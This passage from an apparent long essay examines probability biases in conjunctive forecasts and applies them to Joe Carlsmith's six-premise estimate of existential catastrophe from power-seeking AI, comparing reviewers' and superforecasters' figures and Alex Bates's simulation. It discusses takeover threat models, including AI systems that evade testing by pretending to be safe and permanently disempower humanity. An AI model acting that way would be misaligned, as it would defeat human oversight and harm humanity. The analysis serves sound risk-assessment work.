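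Adding detail alone had little effect in the 1978 experiments, but people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) offer a general account of such effects, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities, which they call unpacking, tends to raise an event's judged probability, while unpacking the alternatives to the event tends to lower it.

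*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai) describes an example from 1997. One group judged the probability that a criminal trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and another judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". The second group gave a higher median estimate, perhaps because some of the first group had forgotten about hung juries. Under support theory, listing a possibility can also make it more salient to people who had already considered it, which is less helpful. So when splitting an event raises its estimated probability, the new estimate may be more or less accurate.

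Tversky and Koehler ran an experiment to rule out the possibility that people might take the items on a list as a hint from the experimenter that these outcomes are likely. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The experimenter had not chosen the digits, so they could not be taken as hints, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

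Unpacking an event into examples can also lower its estimated probability. Hadjichristidis and colleagues recount that Sloman and others found in 2004 that people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease". The listed diseases may have kept people from thinking of more typical and more common ones. In their own four experiments, with 1,115 participants in total, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that varied examples produced higher estimates than similar ones. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found conditions in which people's estimates for the parts add up to less than 100%. For example, one group might judge the chance that alcohol has a lower freezing point than petrol, and another group the chance of the reverse. A list of obscure ways for AI to cause a catastrophe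 could therefore make catastrophe seem less likely.

The best experimental evidence for Yudkowsky's claim comes from support theory, although the link is indirect. By listing six stages that Trump had to survive, Silver unpacked the ways he could lose. A conjunctive chain for AI catastrophe likewise lists points at which people might avert it. If listing these obstacles makes each one seem more formidable, the stage probabilities will be too low before anyone multiplies them.

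### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

Forecasters might overestimate the probability of catastrophe when they list many routes to it, just as they can underestimate it when they list many obstacles. Critics have called the overestimate a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. The forecaster slightly overestimates the probability of each route and then adds the estimates, often without noticing that the routes overlap.

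Suppose there are five routes to catastrophe. In 5% of futures, a single underlying failure, such as developers being unable to control what their AIs want, makes all five lead to catastrophe. Each route also has a 3% chance of doing so alone, in separate futures. Each route therefore has a probability of 8%, but the chance of catastrophe by any of them is

5% + 5 × 3% = 20%.

A forecaster who puts each route at 10% and adds them up gets 50%. The table separates the two mistakes.

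| Method | Each route at 8% (correct) | Each route at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Add the routes | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Treat the routes as independent | 34.1% | 41.0% |
| Allow for the overlap | 20.0% | 25.0% |

The last figure assumes that the forecaster overestimates the shared failure and the separate ones in the same proportion. Most of the error comes from the overlap between routes. Adding accurate figures for every route still doubles the estimated risk, while the small overestimates alone raise it only from 20% to 25%.

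Forecasters seldom write out such a sum. They more often call the case for catastrophe "disjunctive" and leave readers with the impression that the total must be high. Bar-Hillel's participants tended to underestimate the probability of disjunctions, so readers may arrive at a lower total than this criticism assumes. The criticism is stronger when the forecaster adds up the probabilities for them.

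A cumulative chain avoids the double counting if each stage's risk applies only to the futures that have survived the earlier ones. But forecasters can also fail to learn from survival, which is the mirror image of the mistake Yudkowsky attributes to Silver. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy to control, with no risk at any of three milestones, or hard to control, with a 40% risk at each. The risk at the first milestone is 20%. Using 20% at all three gives a total of 48.8%, but the correct total is

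0.5 × (1 − 0.6³) = 39.2%.

Each milestone that passes safely is evidence that AI is easy to control, so the risk falls to 15% at the second milestone and 10.6% at the third.

### Predictions for milestone chains

None of these experiments properly tests the multiple-stage fallacy itself, and direct tests are scarce. Fischhoff came closest with his spinners, because he compared whole-event estimates with products that were correct by construction. The experiments in *Naive probability* used possible real-world events, but they measured whether people's estimates were consistent with one another, not whether they were accurate.

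The findings do predict different errors for different kinds of forecast:

| Finding | Conjunctive chain | Cumulative chain | Unsplit story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets and spinners | Too high by intuition, but multiplying the right inputs corrects this | Too low by intuition, but calculating from the right inputs corrects this | No clear prediction |
| Conjunction fallacy | Too high if the stages read as a convincing story | Too high at any stage that comes with a convincing story | A detailed story gets more than the bare outcome |
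| Fault trees and support theory | Usually lower than an unsplit estimate, because the stages list ways to avoid catastrophe | Usually higher than an unsplit estimate, because the stages list ways for it to happen | Too low if people fail to think of important routes |

The first row matters less for published AI forecasts because forecasters mostly calculate their totals. Their remaining errors are in the estimates for each stage, where a convincing story raises the estimated probability of catastrophe and a list of obstacles lowers it. The experiments don't show which effect is larger for someone who has thought about AI for years.

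A forecaster can get some idea of how splitting affects an estimate by building the chain twice, once from the things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen and once from the things that must go right to prevent it. If the first chain gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and the second a 60% chance of avoiding it, the two add up to only 70%, so at least one set of stage estimates is too low.

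## Joe Carlsmith's six premises and the people who re-estimated them

In April 2021, Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, released *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report on the danger that AI systems will take power from humanity. Carlsmith (2021) multiplied the probabilities of six premises and got about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. Because the estimate requires all six premises to hold, it is open to the complaint that Yudkowsky made about Silver's forecast of Trump's defeat. It has also had unusual scrutiny. Twelve reviewers and a panel of forecasters with strong track records gave their own probabilities for the premises, and their totals range from less than one in a million to more than 77%.

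### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which are AI systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring a lot of power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The second is agentic planning. They use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The third is strategic awareness. Their model represents with reasonable accuracy what they would gain from power over people and their surroundings.

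Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and every premise has a deadline of 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65.0% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52.0% |
| 3. APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
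| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith counts something as an existential catastrophe if it drastically lowers the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically reach.

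Carlsmith took the 65% for premise 1 from his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report, and he encouraged readers to substitute theirs. He gives premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mostly because narrower, more specialised systems might do the work instead. He gives premise 3 only 40%, partly because a system with flawed objectives may still behave well in the situations it meets. He also expects ordinary testing to catch many dangerous systems, unless they successfully pretend to be safe. For premise 4, he expects smaller accidents, or warning shots, to come first and give people a chance to react. Premise 5 is a big step beyond the $1 trillion of damage in premise 4, which is only about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He says he hasn't thought very much about premise 6.

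Premise 1 carries the date. It is the chain's only technical milestone, and Carlsmith gives a probability for a single year instead of an arrival distribution. The other five premises carry the risk:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 7.9%.

The 7.9% is the chance of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible by then. It still depends on when they become feasible, because the deadline applies to the later premises too. If APS systems became feasible in 2068, the later premises would have only two years to come true. The figure therefore averages over early arrivals, which leave decades for a catastrophe to happen, and late ones, which leave almost no time. Carlsmith points out that a later deadline would raise the total.

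In May 2022, Carlsmith added notes to the report raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving reasons or new figures for the premises. Even if APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070, his original figures for the other five premises would give only 7.9%. He had suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, but that still leaves the total just short of 10%. Earlier arrival dates alone can't easily explain the increase, so he probably came to think the systems were more dangerous.

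Premise 5 is a likely candidate for revision. Carlsmith told one of his reviewers that he had been thinking about revising it, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had allowed. If only premise 5 changed, it would have to rise from 40% to 78% to bring the total to 10%.

Carlsmith always treated the 5% as imprecise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Someone else later redid the calculation with probability distributions instead of single figures for the six premises.

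### Reviewers and superforecasters

The reviewers included philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers, and two were anonymous. Their questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, described the claims as loosely defined and stated that even rough probabilities were preferable to words like "plausible". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave the highest overall estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) reached 77% with a three-premise version of the argument, then estimated all six premises off the cuff for comparison.

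Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on shorter-term questions, to forecast the premises. They first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). Open Philanthropy, his employer, paid for the project.

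In the table, "Product" is a person's figures for the premises multiplied together, and "Own total" is the overall estimate the person gave.

| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
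| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 1.7% | 2% |
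| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | no answer | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | n/a | under 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The second anonymous reviewer may have misread the last premise, so that row deserves little weight.

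Most people's overall estimates are close to the product of their probabilities for the six premises. Daniel Kokotajlo's overall estimate is much higher, at 65% compared with a product of 44%, and he was one of two reviewers who raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern. The superforecasters' median overall estimate is five times the product of their median probabilities for the premises. Such a gap can arise even if every forecaster is consistent, because the median forecaster may be a different person for each premise and for the overall estimate. Some of the superforecasters may also have thought that multiplying the premises gave too low an answer.

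The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah estimated the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He reported a result of 3% in the Alignment Newsletter, then raised it to about 4% after deciding that he had set premise 4 too low. This is some evidence that Carlsmith's figures didn't simply anchor everyone who read them, but Shah used the same six premises, so his result isn't evidence against a bias in the format.

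### Which premises produce the spread

The next table starts from Carlsmith's 5.1% and replaces one of his six figures at a time with someone else's.

| Figure replaced | Garfinkel | Aschenbrenner | Superforecasters | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 2.4% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| 2. Incentives | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 3. Alignment harder | 1.9% | 5.1% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
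| 4. $1 trillion damage | 4.0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 3.9% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 10.3% | 12.2% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 4.1% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| All six | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 30.0% | 43.6% |

Premise 5 matters most for three of the five. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a joint probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But they thought people would very probably contain the damage, and their last three figures multiply to 0.5%, compared with 25% for his.

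Leopold Aschenbrenner also expected correction to be fairly easy, because many actors would be competing and better cybersecurity and other AI would help people. Soares expected it to be hard. He thought few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone, so there might never be a large warning shot. If there was one, he expected civilisation to waste it. He called Covid-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and it did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought that a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would bring research bans and intense international coordination. Soares conceded that this might be enough, but thought such an in-between disaster unlikely.

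People with low totals can also hold very different views of the danger. David Wallace's total is only 2%, almost entirely because he gives a low probability to premise 1, which concerns timing. His estimates for the other five premises multiply to 17%, more than twice Carlsmith's 7.9%. With Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1, Wallace's total would be 11%.

Premise 6 involves a value judgement as well as a forecast. Aschenbrenner gave it 50% because he thought the AI systems that took over might have values only subtly different from ours, or better ones. His other estimates imply about a 1% chance that humanity loses power by 2070, and he halves this to 0.5% because he considers that outcome as likely to be acceptable as not. Carlsmith thinks the superforecasters' 40% for this premise also depends largely on philosophy, and he was less inclined to defer to them on it.

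David Thorstad's total depends on two figures, 0.1% for premise 3 and 0.5% for premise 5. Replacing both with Carlsmith's 40% would raise it from 0.00002% to 0.7%. No single premise accounts for the range among the other reviewers. Kokotajlo's estimate is higher than Ben Garfinkel's for each of the six premises, by a factor of five at most. Multiplied together, these moderate differences make Kokotajlo's total 108 times as high, which is the difference between a remote danger and nearly even odds.

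Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had mostly failed to persuade him, he didn't know how far to trust their record on questions decades away, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. Later evidence gives some support to his doubt about their record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants in a similar exercise, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress on the questions that have since resolved. But those results mainly concern how fast AI improves, and Good Judgment's panel expected faster progress than Carlsmith did. They provide little evidence on whether people could contain an AI that was already doing serious harm.

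### The number of premises

Carlsmith knew about Yudkowsky's criticism of multi-premise arguments and accepted that his own might have all the usual problems, including failing to update on earlier premises when estimating later ones. He replied that a short argument or a direct guess can hide how many separate things have to happen. A bias in multi-premise estimates therefore doesn't show that either alternative is better.

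Soares thought he had still underestimated how much the format influences the estimates. People who want to look reasonably uncertain will put each premise near 50%, so a chain of *n* premises tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Soares noted that Carlsmith's 5% is close to their geometric mean, 4.4%, and worried that it mostly reflected the format. The match is weak evidence of this, because many honest estimates would fall between 1.6% and 12.5%.

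In an appendix, Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by restating the argument with three premises:

1. APS systems become feasible (65%).
2. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy (35%).
3. Deployed dangerous systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

The shorter version's probabilities multiply to 4.6%, which Carlsmith also rounds to 5%. The result should have been slightly higher than the six-premise figure of 5.1%, because the shorter version doesn't require strong incentives and so covers more futures. He says such small differences are noise. But the appendix is a weak test of whether the number of premises matters, because he was trying to make the versions agree and was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

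He also reworded both versions as reasons why things will be fine. In the shorter one, there is a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible. If they are feasible, there is a 65% chance that safe ones won't be much harder to build. If safe ones are much harder to build, there is an 80% chance that the dangerous ones won't cause a catastrophe. Humanity avoids catastrophe if any one of these reasons holds, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 − 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or about 95%.

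Soares objected that the positive version changes only the wording, because survival still needs just one thing to go right. If each premise gets a probability of about 50%, the chance of survival comes out at about 7 in 8 with three premises and 63 in 64 with six. Carlsmith answered that he had meant the positive version to address a different bias, the tendency to treat a low probability as the sceptical choice whatever the claim is.

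Soares wanted a chain in which humanity survives only if every condition holds. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes the problem seriously. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might assign these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. The figures are illustrative and not Soares's own.

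Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three. It might survive with less than 20 years' warning, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. This makes a big difference to the answer. If humanity had a 50% chance of surviving in the futures that lack at least one of the three, its overall chance would be

22.5% + 77.5% × 0.5 = 61%.

Soares's chain therefore treats a helpful condition as a necessary one, which is the same weakness critics find in Carlsmith's. Carlsmith thinks some arguments are more conjunctive than others, and that the skill is in choosing stages that match an argument's real structure. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning during a shark attack should get a tiny probability, however the forecaster words it.

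Carlsmith's premises are hard to criticize as unnecessary for catastrophe, because nearly any story of AI systems disempowering humanity includes premises 4 to 6. The main exceptions he could think of involve premises 2 and 3, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, or people mishandling an easy problem. He doubted that these made up more than half the risk. Even if they made up half, the total would only double to about 10%.

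Soares's estimate was lower with six premises (69%) than with three (77%), as he had guessed it would be. One person's off-the-cuff figures can't establish the size of the format's effect. But Soares used Carlsmith's six premises and still got an answer more than ten times Carlsmith's, so most of their disagreement is about AI and how people would respond to it.

### Safe states and 95% confidence

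Carlsmith's premises describe how a catastrophe might happen. The forecaster Eli Lifland objected to this framing and would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He compares this to a strategy board game, where good players look for "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. One such position for humanity might combine an agreement among the main developers to slow down, safe AI systems that police dangerous ones, and much more safety research.

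In theory, the two framings should give consistent answers. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's framing makes readers imagine one AI system, or one set of systems, and ask whether it will escape control. They may then forget how many developers there will be. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that could disempower humanity, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%. That would justify high probabilities for premises 3 to 5, which would seem overconfident to someone picturing a single system. Lifland put his total at 30%, and the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

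Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where nobody deploys such systems. But he thought the question of reaching a good future was too broad for his report, which would then also have to cover human misuse of AI, disasters unrelated to AI, and merely mediocre futures. Lifland replied that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes has to know which situations are stable enough to prevent them.

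The 2070 deadline weakens Lifland's objection to the 5% figure. The world could reach 2070 without a catastrophe but still be unsafe, and this would correctly count as survival so far in Carlsmith's chain. Lifland's objection matters more for the risk over all time, which the chain doesn't estimate.

When Carlsmith shared the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, objected to its conclusion before discussing its premises. A 5% chance of catastrophe implies 95% confidence that there won't be one, which he called "an awful lot of confidence". Bensinger thought the world already looked like one heading for this catastrophe. If present evidence couldn't raise the estimate above 5% or 6%, he wanted to know what a world in real danger would look like. He also thought that someone who studies a question carefully should not end up about 94% confident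 of the wrong answer unless their method is flawed.

Carlsmith replied that sometimes they should. If Bob has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions, it is reasonable to doubt the next one, even if it turns out to be the one he gets right. Bensinger had already admitted a similar exception for a ball drawn from an urn with 17 colours. So the objection depends on whether AI takeover is more like Bob's next prediction or like the natural continuation of what is already happening, and answering that means going back to the premises. Another participant argued that a specific event and its absence aren't symmetrical, because most events as specific as an AI takeover never happen. Without other evidence, the estimate has to depend on how likely each part of the argument is.

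Carlsmith also said he would raise his estimate if the report's reasons for optimism turned out to be wrong. He would do the same if a body of experts as established as climate scientists, with models as good as those in climate science, agreed on a much higher figure, or if people with a record of predicting such events decades ahead expected this one. He was open to 5% being too low, though at times it seemed too high to him.

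Bensinger also suspected that people who worry about AI may shade a 25% or 70% estimate down to something like 5% to avoid sounding like cranks. Another commenter, drawing on geopolitical forecasting, expected the opposite error, arguing that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events and that working through the steps usually corrects the estimate downwards. The conjunction fallacy that Tversky and Kahneman found among forecasters in Istanbul fits this second account.

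### Correlated answers

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the reviewers' answers to look for the source of the bias. It gives little weight to the omitted routes to catastrophe and argues mainly that people underestimate how strongly the premises depend on one another, even when they try to condition each one on the previous one.

The post's evidence is the correlations between the reviewers' answers. Its author first converted the probabilities to log odds, a scale that spreads out values near 0 and 100%. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises, 13 were positive, so reviewers who were more pessimistic than others about one premise tended to be more pessimistic about the rest. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, and all were independent, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

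The author warned readers to give this figure almost no weight. The 15 correlations all come from the same few people, so they are not independent. A result can also be unlikely to occur by chance without the hypothesis being likely to be true. The author also wondered whether the matrix would have appeared in the post if it had shown the opposite pattern.

The way the author handled Soares's answers is another problem. In the reviewers' survey, Soares gave one figure of 95% for premises 2 and 3 together and another for premises 4 to 6. The author split each into equal factors, which made Soares appear very pessimistic about all five premises and pushed their correlations upwards. Even without him, 12 of the 15 correlations are positive among the eight reviewers other than Thorstad who gave a figure for every premise.

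The correlation between reviewers suggests that a few general beliefs influence the answers to several premises. In one of the post's two examples, someone who expects sudden jumps in technology will tend to think that alignment is hard and also that a damaging AI could go on to take over. In the other, someone who thinks that society copes badly with strong incentives will expect people to build APS systems and then to deploy them carelessly. The correlation doesn't prove that any reviewer conditioned badly, since Kokotajlo, for example, may have imagined each stage perfectly and believe that AI is dangerous.

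Conditioning properly would mean revising these general beliefs along with the facts. The post compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer. The trader should then hesitate to bet against it on Boeing, even with a new argument and no idea what information the market price reflects. Similarly, each premise that comes true is evidence in favour of the people who thought it likely, even if their reasoning remains unclear.

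The post also cites a theorem about logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. Suppose a simple procedure keeps producing statements that are consistent with the reasoner's axioms. As the list grows, the reasoner learns to trust the procedure. The probability it gives to the next statement, assuming that all the previous ones are true, approaches 100%, even if it has no independent grounds for believing that statement. But the theorem only covers what happens as the list grows without limit, so it doesn't establish how much to trust the procedure after five statements. Carlsmith's premises also don't come from a simple procedure, so the theorem illustrates the idea but doesn't measure the bias.

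The reviewers' own figures show how large the effect could be. Someone who thinks Garfinkel and Kokotajlo are equally likely to be right might average their answers premise by premise, which gives 54%, 85%, 45%, 70%, 63% and 87%, and an overall probability of 7.7%. But if one of the two is right about everything, the overall probability should be the average of Garfinkel's 0.4% and Kokotajlo's 43.6%, which is 22%. In that case, once the first three premises had come true, the odds would favour Kokotajlo by about 14 to 1, and the probability of premise 4 would be 87% instead of 70%.

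In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith suggested making the common cause a premise in its own right. When he looked for something that might connect the premises, one of his best candidates was that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. He therefore sketched an argument with only two steps: whether AGI arrives by 2070, and whether Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right to think that catastrophe would then be very likely. He gave no numbers for the second step. If AGI has a 65% chance of arriving by then, and there is a 10% chance that people who expect catastrophe with 90% probability are right, this possibility alone contributes

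0.65 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 5.9%,

which is already more than the total from all six premises.

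## A re-run of Carlsmith's chain with uncertain inputs

Carlsmith multiplied six single probabilities, although he was unsure about most of them. Alex Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, replaced each one with a spread of survey answers and simulated a version of the chain thousands of times. Bates's best estimate was a 1.6% chance of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI, and slightly more than half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%. The same respondents gave an average of 23% when asked directly for the overall risk. Bates, whose background is in health economics, attributes the low result to a point about statistics, not to any new insight about AI.

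### The survey and the simulation

Bates wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for changing its views on AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if people build AGI, and it had named 3% as an estimate low enough to change its plans. After the fund closed, Open Philanthropy ran a contest that Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) called a "spiritual successor" in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Bates's essay won a $25,000 third prize in that contest. Schukraft (2023) notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

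The Future Fund's question assumed that AGI would be built and excluded deliberate misuse. Bates therefore dropped Carlsmith's premise about feasibility, removed the 2070 deadline, and added a premise that nobody deliberately gives an AGI a catastrophic task. In *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey*, posted under the name Froolow (2022), Bates asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to estimate the probability of each premise. Bates also found respondents through LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Of the 42 respondents, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert.

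| Premise, given the ones above it | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| AGI permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
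| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate of the total | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Thomas Kwa, who answered 70% to the question on disempowerment, objected to its wording, and Bates later admitted that people had understood "alignment" in different ways.

The simulation uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord devised in 2018 for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large universe. The computer picks one respondent's answer to the first premise at random, then picks again for the second premise, probably from a different person, and so on. It multiplies the six answers to get the risk in one simulated world. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. About 51% of the worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. When Bates used only the experts' answers, the share of worlds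 below 3% fell to roughly 35–40%.

Bates explains the low results by noting that high and low answers don't cancel out when they are multiplied. A single low answer can greatly reduce the product, and no high answer can make up for it. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give 1.3%. If the last answer is 100% instead, the product is 13%, the same as after the first four.

High and low answers cancel out across simulated worlds, though not within a single world. If the last answer is 10% in one world and 100% in another, the chain gives risks of 1.3% and 13%, which average 7.1%. It gives the same 7.1% when the last answer is 55%, the average of 10% and 100%. When the premises are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products always equals the product of the arithmetic means, so spreading out the answers around the same mean can't lower the average risk.

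### Which average is the probability

A small example shows how the averages come apart. Suppose there are two premises, and for each one the right probability is equally likely to be 1%, 50% or 80%. There are nine equally likely worlds, with these risks:

| | Second premise 1% | Second premise 50% | Second premise 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First premise 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| First premise 50% | 0.5% | 25% | 40% |
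| First premise 80% | 0.8% | 40% | 64% |

The geometric mean of nine numbers is the ninth root of their product. Bates converted each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), took the geometric mean of the odds, and converted the result back into a probability.

| Average of the nine risks | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 19.1% | The probability of catastrophe |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | A compromise between the nine figures, if they were forecasts by nine people |
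| Geometric mean | 2.5% | The typical size of the risk, counted in multiples |
| Median | 0.8% | The risk in the middle world |

Counting futures shows why the arithmetic mean is the probability. In 90,000 futures, 10,000 from each world, catastrophe happens in 17,161, or 19.1%. The three worlds with a risk of 40% or more account for 14,400 of those catastrophes. These dangerous worlds have far less influence on the geometric mean and the median, which depend mainly on the many small risks.

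Bates's results show that 1.6% is too low to be the overall probability. If 5% of worlds have at least a 50% risk, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points. The arithmetic mean of the simulated risks was 9.65%, which Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Schukraft's announcement, thought should have been the headline figure.

A commenter on the essay illustrated the same objection with a bet. One coin is fair, and another lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The chance that both land heads is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%, but taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. A gambler who wins $80 on two heads and loses $20 otherwise would make $5 on average, but anyone who believed the 9% figure would turn the bet down.

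The comparison with aliens fails at the same point, because the risk of catastrophe is already a probability. Bates quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's example, in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The expected number is five billion, but there is still a 50% chance that there are none. Ted Sanders, another commenter on the contest results, found this a sensible way to dissolve the Fermi paradox, because the expected number of civilisations and the chance of there being none are different quantities. But if God flips a coin to decide whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is the average, 18%.

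The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend as a way to pool several forecasters' opinions. Jaime Sevilla argued in the same discussion that it has scored best in practice on complex events. But Bates presents the simulated products as worlds humanity might be living in, and Sevilla has recommended the arithmetic mean for mutually exclusive possibilities. Bates only weakly preferred the geometric mean and said that the whole distribution mattered more than any average of it.

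That distribution can help identify what to research. Bates compares it to buying a house with an apparent 10% yearly risk of fire, then learning that the risk is 50% if a bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if he didn't. The owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to sell. Bates likewise recommends more research on whether people could contain a misaligned AI, because this factor most distinguishes safe worlds from dangerous ones.

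However, the survey can't show whether the spread in its answers reflects uncertainty about a fixed fact, like the wiring. As another commenter pointed out, someone might answer 50% because survival depends on future luck, or because alignment is equally likely to be very easy or very hard. Research could reduce the second person's uncertainty much more than the first's, but both answers enter the simulation as 50%.

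Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from switching averages, though Bates describes it as the effect of taking uncertainty into account. The 18.7% is a product of six geometric means of odds, and answers near 100% pull those means up. At a commenter's request, Bates multiplied the arithmetic means instead and got 9.7%, almost the same as the simulation's arithmetic mean. The rest of the fall, from 9.7% to 1.6%, came from averaging the simulated products by their odds.

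### Mixing different people's answers

Even 9.65% is probably too low as a summary of what the respondents believed, because the simulation breaks up each person's set of answers. Suppose a pessimist gives 90% to both of two premises and an optimist gives 10% to both. Their own totals are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Drawing each premise separately gives four equally likely products:

| First answer from | Second answer from | Product |
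|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | Pessimist | 81% |
| Pessimist | Optimist | 9% |
| Optimist | Pessimist | 9% |
| Optimist | Optimist | 1% |

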